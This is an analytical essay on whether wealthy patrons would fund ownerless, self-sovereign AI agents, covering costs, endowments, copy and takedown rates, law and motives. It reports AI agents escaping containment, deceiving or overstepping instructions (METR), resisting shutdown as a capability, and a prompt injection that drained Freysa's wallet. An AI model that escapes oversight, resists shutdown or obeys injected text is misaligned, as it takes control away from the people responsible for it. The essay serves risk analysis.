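An agent needs hardware for as long as it runs, and something has to pay for it. Qu and colleagues give two conditions for a self-sovereign agent to last without a sponsor. Its expected revenue must cover its operating cost, and new copies must start faster than anyone shuts old ones down. A patron's money can replace the revenue, but the second condition depends mostly on what other people do.

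### Revenue against cost

The first condition is:

E[R] ≥ C = inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

R is what the agent earns over some period, such as a week. E[R] is the average it can expect to earn, and C is what it spends over the same period. The cost has five parts:

- *Inference* is running the model.
- *Tools* are outside services and other companies' models that the agent pays to use.
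- *Cloud* is the rent for servers and storage.
- *Transactions* are the fees on cryptocurrency payments.
- *Retries* are the money wasted on attempts that fail.

For an agent that runs its own copy of an open-weight model, most of the cost of inference is already in the cloud bill. The condition also concerns averages, so an agent that earns enough over a year can still run out of money in a bad month if it has no reserves.

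Small agents can apparently earn enough to cover their operating costs. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs roughly a dollar an hour to operate, or $168 a week, so an agent with that income and that model would just about break even. But a dollar an hour is the price of using a model on somebody else's servers, and whoever runs those servers can cut the agent off. Renting a whole server costs about $25 an hour, or $4,200 a week, and the blogging agent's earnings would have covered about a twentieth of that.

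The Remote Labor Index, the test built from real freelance projects, is a better guide to what agents could earn. An agent succeeds on a project if its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

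The projects had cost an average of about $630 each when people did them. If clients paid an agent that much for every acceptable result and nothing for the rest, it would need about 350 successes a year to pay for one server. That would take 38 attempts a day at the 2025 success rate, but only two or three at Fable 5.2's rate, which an agent on one server might well manage.

This calculation overstates the agent's likely earnings. A few large projects, which are probably harder, raise the average price well above the typical one. Clients would also stop hiring a freelancer who failed three times in five. An ownerless agent could not rely on Fable 5.2, because Anthropic can withdraw access, and an open-weight model would probably score lower. Qu and colleagues point out that most such tests set isolated tasks, whereas an agent in business has to find work, get past rules against automated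 accounts and adjust when a line of work stops paying.

Agents that succeed at earning money would also drive down the price of their work. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, a newsletter essay on self-sovereign AI, predicts that agents will compete for gig work until it pays them only enough to subsist. If thousands of agents can do a job for the cost of their hardware, the job's price will tend towards that cost. The agents would then barely break even, with no money left for emergencies or new copies.

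### What an endowment changes

A patron can pay the difference between an agent's costs and its revenue in advance. If the agent costs C a year to run and earns R, an endowment of W lasts about W/(C − R) years. If the endowment is invested and returns at least C − R a year, it never runs out.

The example below assumes an agent that earns nothing and rents one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. It uses the rental prices EconoTimes reported for October 2026, a round figure of $25 between them, and a 4% return.

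| Price of one server per hour | Cost per year | Endowment for one server | Endowment for 100 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $21.92 (average of completed rentals) | $192,000 | $4.8 million | $480 million |
| $25 (round figure) | $219,000 | $5.5 million | $550 million |
| $28.24 (median advertised price) | $247,000 | $6.2 million | $620 million |

Many people who are rich but not billionaires could therefore afford one server, while a hundred would take about half of a billion-dollar fortune. One server may not be enough, though, because its eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, and a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs 1,000.

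A smaller endowment of two million dollars would still pay for the $25-an-hour server for about nine years if the money earned no return, and for eleven or twelve years if it earned 4% a year. An agent that earned half its own costs would need only half as much money to run for the same time.

The "never runs out" version assumes a steady 4% return, which is doubtful because such returns normally come from bonds, shares or bank deposits, and the institutions that hold those want to know who the owner is. Cryptocurrency in a wallet can rise or fall a great deal, but it doesn't pay a dependable income. The return must also keep up with rents for these chips, which have been rising lately. These problems don't matter much in practice, since $5.5 million would last 25 years with no return at all, and it's hard to believe that software released in 2026 would still be worth running in 2051.

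An endowment changes the agent's behaviour as well as its lifespan. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent trying to maximise its revenue will discover that crime pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended that. Hyperdimensional likewise guesses that many self-sovereign agents will turn to crime because the margins are high. An agent with enough money for 25 years of rent has less reason to commit crimes for profit. It also needs no customers, so a ban from a freelance marketplace does it little harm. But a wealthy ideologue may have given the agent a harmful goal from the start.

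### Copies against takedowns

Qu and colleagues write the second condition as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, where λ_spawn is the number of new copies that start successfully per week or month and λ_takedown is the number of copies that somebody shuts down in the same period.

Suppose that, on average, each copy of the agent starts another every ten weeks and survives for twenty. New copies then appear at twice the rate that old ones disappear. Even so, in a standard model of population growth, a lineage that begins with one copy has a 50% chance of dying out, because the first copy may be lost before it starts another. With ten copies at the start, the chance that all their lineages die out is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. If copies are taken down faster than they are launched, the population always dies out eventually, however many copies it began with.

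A patron's money can buy a larger starting population, but it can't reverse an unfavourable ratio. It also has to pay for every copy, so the $5.5 million that would run one server for 25 years would run 25 servers for only one year. Copies that earn nothing can therefore replace each other but can't multiply for long.

The model's other weakness is more serious for the patron: it treats each takedown as independent of the others. Copies of an agent run the same AI model, behave in similar ways and may draw on the same funds, so an investigator who learns to recognise one can find the others much more easily. Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies and governments would make such agents rarer without preventing them altogether, since no single authority covers every provider and country. That may be right about agents in general, but it is less reassuring to a patron who has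 paid for one particular agent.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether agents could survive a determined search. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries.

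Those are the abilities an agent needs when someone is looking for it, and a patron can't easily supply them in advance. The comparison is inexact, because METR studied agents inside companies that own the hardware and can inspect it, whereas a patron's agent would run on hardware belonging to strangers who may not be looking. The patron's agent would also start with money and human help. METR's assessment dates from the first half of 2026, when METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

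METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish, or appear to finish. Somebody at a company may notice this, but an ownerless agent that mistakes a broken backup for a working one has nobody to correct it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026, according to the listing in *Reports*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Commentators drew different lessons from the best-known case, in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's networks. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, saw deep flaws in the labs' security and in AI regulation. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, thought talk of AI going rogue was self-serving hype that would steer regulators towards the wrong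 fixes.

A patron would release an agent deliberately, so what OpenAI's agents did after escaping matters more here than how they escaped. Hyperdimensional points out that they didn't copy their weights or try to obtain replacement compute, which they would have needed to do to survive a shutdown. But surviving wasn't their task, so the case is weak evidence about whether they could have done it. The essay says today's best systems may already have the abilities that self-sovereignty requires, which goes further than METR's findings.

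### Seven capabilities, and which of them are for sale

CNAS's *Sovereign Agents* (Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, autumn 2026) sets a different standard from that of Qu and colleagues. Hermes (2026) lists the report's seven capabilities in *Guilty On Two Counts*, a summary written by an AI agent for a personal blog. Two make up "minimal sovereignty", and the other five extend it. The last column below is an assessment of what a patron's money could contribute.

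| Capability | Group | What money contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Sustain hosting | Minimal | The rent, though not the supplier's consent |
| Evolve directives (change its own goals) | Minimal | Nothing directly |
| Acquire resources | Expanded | A substitute, while the endowment lasts |
| Grow a population of copies | Expanded | More copies, for fewer years |
| Coordinate agents | Expanded | Engineering and testing before release |
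| Resist shutdown | Expanded | Spare copies, but little judgement |
| Improve itself | Expanded | Compute for experiments |

By this list, an agent can be minimally sovereign without earning anything, which suits a patron with an endowment. The second capability suits such a patron less well. CNAS distinguishes a sovereign agent, which pursues its own survival indefinitely, from a "persistent" one, which runs outside human control but has a fixed goal it could complete. A patron with a cause would presumably want a persistent agent. It would still be ownerless, and if its task were very long, it might be indistinguishable from a sovereign agent for years.

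An agent that can't revise its goal may spend the endowment pursuing something that has become impossible or pointless. One that can revise its goal may drop the patron's cause in favour of whatever keeps it running, as Hu and Fangting expected of abandoned agents. More money doesn't help with either problem.

### Who owns the money

Legal systems don't currently treat AI software as a legal person, so an agent can't own its endowment. It can hold the cryptographic keys to a wallet, which in practice lets it spend the contents. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) describe agents that control resources in a way nobody can override, a property they say the agents inherit from the ledgers and networks on which they run. But even if the agent holds the keys, when the patron dies the heirs or creditors may have a claim to the money, as Nikolai Schmit's family did to his, and a court can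 order any company that handles the money to hand it over.

A trust is the traditional way to set money aside for a purpose. It needs trustees, who are people or companies, and a court can remove them or tell them what to do. They could also stop paying the agent's bills. A patron who uses a trust has therefore transferred control to somebody else rather than leaving it with no one.

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that existing law might already allow a company to operate without any people. In Bayern's scheme, a person founds a limited liability company, adopts an operating agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraws as its only member. The company can still own property and sign contracts, so in effect the program can too.

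Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern misreads the statutes, which commonly require a company with no members to wind up its affairs. A judge might also refuse to enforce an arrangement that legislators plainly never had in mind. No court is known to have upheld such an arrangement.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, saw the possibility as a more serious danger. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki gave that name to companies controlled by an algorithm with no human above it, and argued that they did not need Bayern's device. Governments that register companies generally don't know who makes a company's decisions, and they compete with one another for fees, so none has much reason to tighten its rules alone. LoPucki expected such entities to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish is the greatest advantage.

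In 2026 Argentina produced a proposal for entities without a human controller, which moved the idea of recognising them in law from law reviews into politics. Legal recognition would help an endowed agent keep running, because a registered company can open accounts and lease servers, but it would also make the agent easier to find and sue. Qu and colleagues favour a limited form of legal personality for this reason. Under their version, an agent set up to escape control would lose much of what made it ownerless, because a court could fine it, freeze its funds or require it to carry insurance, and the people who enabled or profited from it would remain liable.

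### Suppliers and thieves

Even an agent with undisputed funds must find someone willing to sell to it. Server companies can ask who their customer is, and because AI chips are scarce, they have plenty of other customers. If a member of the patron's staff signs the contract, that person can cancel it. Buying servers doesn't solve the problem, because they would need a building with an address, an electricity account and someone to replace broken parts.

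An agent with millions of dollars and no supervisor will attract thieves. Language models read instructions and other text in the same way, so a stranger can get a model to follow orders placed in a message or a web page. Qu and colleagues list unauthorised transfers of funds among the results of such attacks. In November 2024 the developers of Freysa, an agent with its own wallet, told it never to release the money and charged the public for the chance to talk it into doing so. The 482nd message worked, and its sender collected about $47,000.

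That was a game, and newer models are harder to fool. But a $5.5 million endowment is more than a hundred times as large a prize, and thieves could keep trying for years. An ownerless agent would have no human treasurer to notice the first odd payment and call the bank. It would have to detect the fraud itself, and if it had been fooled into making the payment, it might well not recognize the fraud afterward.

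The endowment formula ignores risks of this kind, which also limit an agent's life. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a theft, a court order or a coordinated takedown permanently stops the agent. Its chance of lasting 25 years is then 0.9^25, or about 7%, even though the patron has paid the rent for the whole period. Doubling the endowment would not change that figure.

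## Why a wealthy ideologue would give up control

An endowment can pay for an agent's servers for decades, but once the agent has no owner, nobody can correct it. The same money would buy an agent that takes orders, so it is hard to see why anyone with a cause would prefer one that doesn't.

### The control objection

The best reason to doubt that a release will happen is that it seems to defeat its own purpose. The objection has three premises:

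1. A wealthy ideologue wants particular outcomes, such as a revolution or a religious state.
2. Nobody can hold an ownerless agent to a particular outcome.
3. Anyone who wants a particular outcome would rather have an agent they can steer towards it.

If all three are true, the wealthy ideologue will keep the agent.

Most of the patrons in the historical cases wanted something specific. Gerrit Smith wanted to end slavery, and an armed band that chose its own enemies would have been no use to him. For some people, though, giving up control is itself the goal. In August 1998, animal-rights activists opened the cages of about 6,000 mink at a fur farm near the New Forest in southern England. The mink attacked pets and wildlife, and people trapped or shot many of them. The activists objected to the cages and can't have had a plan for what 6,000 mink would do next.

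Probably nobody can hold an ownerless agent to an outcome. Its goal may drift towards whatever keeps it funded, and written rules are weak protection. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, a critique of one set of rules for an autonomous agent, points out that words like "harm" and "genuine value" take judgement to apply. An agent capable of that judgement can also rationalise a convenient interpretation. But this risk won't deter a patron who puts too much faith in the rules, because they will expect the agent to stay loyal.

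People with a cause might not prefer an agent they can steer, because others could use that control against the cause. If a patron can stop the agent, a judge can order the patron to stop it, and a blackmailer can threaten the patron into doing so. An heir who disagrees with the cause could also shut the agent down. A patron who expects the authorities to step in might decide that the agent is safer without an owner.

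Suppose the patron cares only about whether the agent is still serving the cause in ten years. Let s be the chance that it is still running by then, and g the chance that, if it is running, it still has the right goal. Releasing the agent is better than owning it only if

s(released) × g(released) > s(owned) × g(owned).

A patron who expects to be arrested might estimate that an agent they own has a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of keeping its goal, or an 18% chance of both. If a released agent has a 50% chance of surviving and a 30% chance of keeping its goal, the chance of both is 15%, so keeping the agent is the better option. If the chance of keeping the goal rises to 40%, the chance of both is 20%, and release is better. These figures are invented, but they show that the objection fails only for a patron whose ownership is precarious. Someone with a lawful cause and good lawyers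 has little to gain from a release. For a patron who wants the agent to be free, only its survival matters.

A patron could also announce a release and secretly keep a key. The patron would then retain most of their control until someone found out, and outsiders would have trouble telling this from a real release. Some people who say they have given up control of an agent will probably still have it.

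### Believing that AI should inherit the future

Successionism looks like the most natural motive for a release. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made an early case for it in *Mind Children* (1988). Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his view that human genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing AIs, "the children of our minds", that will replace us. Yet Moravec did not want to give up control of the machines. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that our main job in the 21st century would be to keep the robot industries cooperative by passing laws that require them to be nice.

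Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, is probably the most eminent living advocate. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he gave a four-step argument:

1. No government or organisation runs the world on behalf of a united humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, whatever is most intelligent will gain resources and power.

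Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable, and he encourages people to feel proud of it. In the talk abstract *The future of AI*, he adds that people should seek decentralised cooperation rather than centralised control based on fear.

None of the four steps gives anyone a reason to pay for a release. If succession is coming anyway, a billionaire doesn't need to fund it, unless he wants to see it in his lifetime. Sutton also told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and releasing an agent that nobody could stop would impose change on everyone else.

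Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, holds a more selective version of this view. He wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so powerful and wise that they would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". A WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society describes a symposium on the idea in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Faggella told the reporter that the event was about a "posthuman transition", not AI that serves forever as a tool. The venue suggests that the idea has reached people with money, though hosting a discussion is a much smaller step than funding an agent. Not everyone who attends these events agrees with him. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that the former congressman Brad Carson argued in a speech at one of them that AI should remain a tool.

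Faggella's standard gives a patron a reason to wait, because somebody has to judge whether an AI is worthy before handing over control. An agent that an engineer adapted from a downloaded model to run on rented servers would be an unlikely candidate. Faggella discussed which kinds of succession to avoid in a January 2026 interview with NonZero Newsletter. He also accepts some regulation of AI, according to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*.

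Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and wants AI to develop as fast as possible. In its founding notes, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing under a pseudonym, and a co-author declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence. On that view, it would be acceptable for machines to replace humans. But the movement campaigns for less regulation and more open-source software. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, one of its best-known supporters, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", which is close to the opposite of wanting an agent with no master.

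### Other beliefs that fit a release

Some people think it would be wrong to own an AI. At a 2023 conference in Toronto, Sutton suggested that people might come to regard some AIs as citizens and said that treating powerful ones as slaves would be unethical (Rifat, *What is the future of AI alignment?*). He later compared an AI's off switch to a button for turning off a misbehaving child, in a *Wall Street Journal* essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Of all these beliefs, this one comes closest to calling for an ownerless agent, because it is an objection to ownership itself. But Sutton didn't call for one. He excluded systems such as self-driving cars and asked researchers only to consider the idea.

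Releasing an agent would also be a poor way to help it, because it would have to pay for its own servers and protect itself from theft. Anyone who thinks an AI can suffer should worry about that, just as someone who cares about mink might worry about what happens to those released into the New Forest. Campaigners who take AI welfare seriously generally ask instead for laws and better treatment by AI companies.

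A different tradition values software that no state can stop. The mathematician Eric Hughes wrote in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993) that "software can't be destroyed" and that nobody can shut down a widely dispersed system. Hughes was writing about encryption, but programmers have since applied the same principle to money. In 2020 the developers of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency payments come from, permanently gave up their power to change its core programs. The United States imposed sanctions on the service in 2022, but two years later an appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't treat the core programs as property, because nobody could own or control them.

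The developers gave up control to protect their cause, which is a counterexample to the claim that ideologues prefer to keep control. It worked partly because the programs do the same thing every time, so the developers knew what they were leaving behind. An AI agent is much less predictable. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain on which Tornado Cash runs, has rejected applying the principle to agents. In February 2026 he wrote that Ethereum's purpose is "to liberate us" and warned that distancing humans from powerful AI would raise the risk of an irreversible anti-human outcome, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*.

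Another belief is that computation cannot be unsafe because it is only mathematics. This doesn't give anyone a reason to release an agent, but it removes the main reason not to. The belief seems to confuse a model with what people connect to it. Arithmetic alone can't hurt anyone, but an agent can do harm through its bank balance and internet connection. The best-known public version of the argument is in Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which describes AI as mathematics and code "owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". It doesn't support releasing an ownerless agent, which fits none of those descriptions.

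A few people want humanity to end. In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), the philosopher Émile P. Torres called them "omnicidal agents", meaning people who would destroy humanity if they could. Torres's examples include apocalyptic believers, radical environmentalists, and people who think that only extinction can end suffering. *The People Cheering for Humanity’s End*, an essay by the critic Adam Kirsch, traces one strand of this thinking to disgust at what humans have done to nature. Most people who hold such views harm nobody. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for instance, asks its supporters not to have children.

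An omnicidal patron would be using the agent as a weapon, so the control objection applies in full. An agent that might stop trying to kill people is an unreliable weapon, and a patron who wants everyone dead has more reason than almost anyone to care whether it keeps that goal. Such a patron might still give up control, either because they believe any uncontrolled AI will eventually turn on humanity or because there is no future in which control would be useful. Aum Shinrikyo was the richest group in the weapons cases with a doctrine of this kind, and its leader, Asahara, kept control of everything he could.

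| Belief | What its advocates generally ask for | What it implies about an ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Succession is inevitable | Acceptance and cooperation | Permits one |
| AI should be a worthy successor | Careful choice of the successor | Permits one only after AI has proved itself |
| Effective accelerationism | Faster development, less regulation | Permits one |
| Owning an AI is wrong | Rights or autonomy for some AIs | Comes close to calling for one |
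| No state should be able to stop software | Systems without administrators | Calls for ownerless software, though not for AI |
| Computation cannot be unsafe | Few limits on AI | Permits one |
| Humanity should end | Usually fewer births | Permits one as a means |

Most advocates of these views do not propose deliberately releasing autonomous AI agents. A wealthy patron would have to take that further step themselves, as people with extreme beliefs sometimes do.

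### Beliefs that need an owner

Many ambitious plans for AI depend on keeping control of it. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that many people in Silicon Valley who expect something to replace the human species want to be part of the replacement. They hope to merge with machines or upload their minds, which requires an AI that does what they want. Torres contrasts this with building autonomous AIs that displace humans like an invasive species on an island. Torres is a fierce critic of both camps, and some of the people described would reject the label "pro-extinctionist". The distinction is still useful, because a billionaire who hopes to live for a thousand years has a strong reason to keep control of the AI that is supposed to make that possible.

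A nationalist or a religious militant also needs control, because an AI that might change sides would be of little use to either.

Some people do expect humans to hand power to AI, but to an AI that humans have chosen carefully. An essay published by Forethought, a research organisation, argues that humanity should aim for a handoff in which AIs make most of the important moral decisions, and that the real danger is handing off to the wrong ones. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people she met in San Francisco regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One of them, who worked at a leading lab, said it wasn't his preference but he could see no alternative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that such a handover is unwanted but have no better plan. People who favour a careful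 handover would have good reason to oppose one rich person releasing an agent that hasn't earned humanity's trust.

Even a patron whose beliefs do fit releasing an agent has a cheaper option, which is to publish a model's weights. This is lawful in most places, no one can recall the model afterward, and other people pay for the hardware to run it. It also earns the publisher thanks. Elon Musk's xAI published the weights of its Grok-1 model in March 2024, and DeepSeek became famous partly by giving its models away. A patron who wants to speed up AI, or to keep governments from controlling it, achieves more this way than by releasing one agent on a rented server.

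A published model does nothing until someone runs it, and the person who runs it can turn it off. Publishing a model therefore won't satisfy a patron who thinks AI should be free or who wants it to act without people. Such patrons are presumably a small minority of those who would otherwise be tempted to release an autonomous agent.

### Motives without a doctrine

An artist may want to release an agent just to see what happens. In 2014 the Swiss art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik gave a program called Random Darknet Shopper $100 in bitcoin a week to buy random goods from an illegal online market, and a gallery displayed whatever arrived. The purchases included ecstasy pills and a fake Hungarian passport. Police seized the exhibits, returned nearly all of them and brought no charges. The artists could have stopped the program at any time, and all it could do was make one purchase a week.

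Rich buyers pay for dangerous software as art. In 2019 somebody bid $1.345 million for *The Persistence of Chaos*, an old laptop carrying six notorious pieces of malware. The seller had disabled its internet connection. An ownerless agent released as art would be a similar piece, but connected to the internet. Its sponsor wouldn't mind giving up control, because no outcome would count as a failure. The performance might also need to last only a few weeks, which would make upkeep much less of a problem.

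A patron close to death has another reason to give up control, which is that they will soon lose it anyway. They can leave the agent to other people or to nobody. The French bitcoin donor, who apparently died soon after making his gift, held back nothing. People who inherit a cause don't always serve it. Henry Ford II resigned from the board of the Ford Foundation in 1976, complaining that it had lost touch with the capitalism that paid for it. A dying patron might trust software more than trustees, though the software's goals may drift too.

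Deniability is a weaker motive for giving up control, because a patron who wants to cause harm without being blamed can hide their connection to the agents and still control them. Releasing the agents means the patron sends no further orders that investigators could trace, but they could still trace the staff and payments that came earlier.

### People who say they will do it

The most direct evidence of intent comes from Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional. In his 2026 essay on self-sovereign AI, Ball writes that he has met people, some "quite well-resourced", who told him they intend to deliberately release swarms of such agents. He says some see it as "a kind of performance art", and others are fanatically committed to the idea that digital computation can never be unsafe.

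Neither reason involves a wish for AI to replace humanity or for people to die. The control objection applies to neither, since an artist needs no particular outcome and someone who thinks nothing can go wrong sees no need for an off switch. For the same reasons, these people may take few precautions, whereas a patron who worried about harm might at least choose the agent's goal carefully.

Ball doesn't endorse deliberate releases. He thinks people may one day regard them as crimes, "or at least grave sins", and he compares the arrival of these agents to the introduction of a new species into an ecosystem. But he considers their arrival inevitable, whether companies lose control of them or somebody releases them on purpose. He opposes a complete ban because it would push law-abiding agents into crime. He wants agents to carry permanent identifiers instead, so that companies could refuse to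 deal with those that misbehave and governments could freeze their assets. He would also restrict agents' access to property and physical machinery.

Ball is well placed to meet such people. He was an architect of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and OpenAI hired him in June 2026 to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). His job at OpenAI gives critics a reason to doubt his testimony, because fear of uncontrolled agents could help large labs win rules against open-weight models. Ball anticipates this complaint and argues that society may want more open-weight models for self-defence, which makes it less likely that he invented the story to promote such rules.

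The larger problem is how little he reports. He names nobody and doesn't say how many people he means. "Quite well-resourced" could describe a start-up founder with two million dollars or a billionaire. He doesn't mention anyone spending money or hiring engineers. People in his circles also use terms loosely, so someone who promises to release a self-sovereign agent may mean one that has its own wallet but runs on somebody's company account.

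It is also odd that they told Ball, since anyone planning what they thought was a crime would be unwise to mention it to a former White House adviser. Their openness fits the reasons he gives, because an artist wants an audience and a person who believes AI is harmless has nothing to hide. It also fits idle boasting. His testimony is fairly good evidence that some wealthy people say they want to release autonomous agents, but much weaker evidence that any of them will. The more dangerous patrons would presumably keep quiet, so Ball would be unlikely to meet them, or at least to learn what they wanted.

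### Truth Terminal

Andreessen has already given money to an AI agent unconditionally. On 9 July 2024 he sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address posted by Truth Terminal, a chatbot that wrote crude jokes and philosophical remarks on X. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, had built the bot. The Information reports that it had a few dozen followers at first.

That October an anonymous developer created a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, and the bot promoted it without prompting from Ayrey. The coin was worth about $300 million by the time Horowitz and Andreessen discussed the episode on their podcast (*Truth Terminal*, 2024), and more than $500 million at its peak that month. Some news reports claimed that the bot had launched the coin itself. Protos corrected them in *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, adding that Ayrey personally controlled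 Truth Terminal, edited its code and could shut it down at any time. In Protos' view, Andreessen knew that he was giving the money to Ayrey.

Neither man is a wealthy ideologue in the sense used here, since a small research grant to an artist doesn't involve accepting grave harm. The episode is relevant because the patron gave up control of the money while the maker kept control of the agent. Andreessen's firm made another grant in June 2025. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) announced it as support for work on "semi-autonomous agents", and it also went to Ayrey by name. A rich person can evidently enjoy paying for an agent without wanting to direct it, but so far the money has gone to a human.

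### Stable Diffusion

Stability AI gave up much of its control over Stable Diffusion, an image model it had paid to train, when it published the weights in August 2022. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, put the cost of training at about $600,000. The licence prohibited harmful uses, and users soon worked out how to remove the filter against explicit images.

Stability AI couldn't undo this, and it had perhaps given up more control than it had wanted to. In October Runway, another company that had worked on the model, published an updated version. Stability AI asked the hosting site to take it down, then dropped the request. In November Stability AI released a version trained on far less explicit material, but many users stayed with the older ones.

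The company also did well out of the release, at least at first. It raised $101 million that October and kept its name, its staff and the right to sell later models. The release brought in millions of new users but didn't create an ownerless agent, because an image model does nothing until somebody asks for a picture. The case suggests that a patron who wants to be known as the person who set AI free can get much of that reputation lawfully.

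### Automaton

The Automaton project comes closest to an ownerless agent in its stated aim. According to CryptoRank, the developer Sigil Wen announced it on 17 February 2026 as an AI that covers its own costs, improves itself and replicates without a human. Conway Research's project page, *Automaton*, describes it as a "sovereign AI agent" and adds "No human operator required."

Each automaton begins with a cryptocurrency wallet and an instruction from whoever launched it. It can then rent servers, edit its own code and look for paid work. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks, and at zero it stops. A successful automaton can start a "child" with its own wallet. Three fixed laws require every automaton never to harm anyone, to earn its living honestly and never to deceive. The first law takes priority even over the automaton's survival.

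The people behind the project kept more control than you would expect from its slogans. The person who launches an automaton can inspect every change it makes, and can use the project's tools to read its logs and top up its funds. The automatons run on Conway Cloud, for which Wen has been buying servers, and they use models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which can cut them off. An automaton can copy itself, but while all the copies run on Conway Cloud, its operator can stop them together, so they fall short of the Level 3 that Qu and colleagues describe. Anyone can also download the code and run it elsewhere, in which case the owner of that computer can shut it down.

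It is also unclear whether the automatons earn enough to cover their costs. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview two days after the announcement, reports that Wen was funding the agents himself. He was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, which agents used up within minutes, and had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. He said that thousands of automatons were running but was vague about which of them made money, on the grounds that successful traders don't reveal their methods.

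Wen argues that building such agents where everyone can watch is safer than building them in secret. COAI Research doubts that watching is enough, since the person who launched an automaton can audit it but has no obligation to step in. It concedes that the current versions probably can't do serious harm. The project shows that a developer can advertise an agent that needs no human and attract volunteers. A patron with much more money could do the same, though the project doesn't show a wealthy ideologue doing so.

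### Bitcoin's missing founder

Bitcoin is the best precedent for a founder who left completely. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design in 2008, started the network in January 2009, and stopped posting in public in December 2010. In April 2011 Nakamoto told a fellow developer that they had moved on to other things. Researchers estimate that the founder holds around a million bitcoins, worth tens of billions of dollars at most prices since 2021. The coins appear to be unspent, and nobody knows whether the reason is principle, caution, lost keys or death.

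Bitcoin probably benefited from its founder's departure. A founder who had stayed would have been the obvious person to sue, arrest or lobby. Without one, a government that dislikes Bitcoin has nobody to order to shut it down. A patron who thinks like the makers of Tornado Cash could reasonably take this as evidence that giving up control makes a project stronger.

However, Nakamoto left only after other people could look after the software. In August 2010 somebody exploited a bug to create 184 billion bitcoins, thousands of times more than the 21 million the system was meant to issue. Nakamoto released a fix within hours, and the people running the network installed it. When an accidental split threatened the network in 2013, long after Nakamoto had left, Bitcoin had no owner to step in, but other developers and the largest operators agreed on a way to fix it.

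The owners of the computers that run Bitcoin also earn new coins and fees, so thousands of strangers keep it going for profit and it needs no endowment. The companies that rent servers to an ownerless agent have no such stake in its survival. To make an agent as durable as Bitcoin, a patron would have to give many people a steady reason to want it to survive, and then hope that what they wanted from it matched the cause.

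## What could expose or deter a patron

A patron paying for an ownerless agent would need engineers, a bank, rented servers and probably someone to draw up legal papers. The people providing these services would each see part of the project and might not share the belief behind it, so any of them could expose it. Bitcoin's founder, by contrast, had no payroll and, as far as anyone knows, no landlord or lawyer. The threat of punishment might also deter a patron, but it is unclear which laws a release would break.

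### Who might notice

Engineers see most of the technical plan. An instruction to remove the off switch, or to give the software sole control of a wallet, would be hard to explain as a business decision. In the United States, an engineer who notices such an instruction generally has no duty to report it. The federal offence of misprision requires actively concealing a felony, so keeping quiet isn't enough. In Britain, under the Terrorism Act 2000, anyone with information that they know or believe might help prevent an act of terrorism must tell the authorities. But that duty applies only if the planned release counts as terrorism, which is doubtful.

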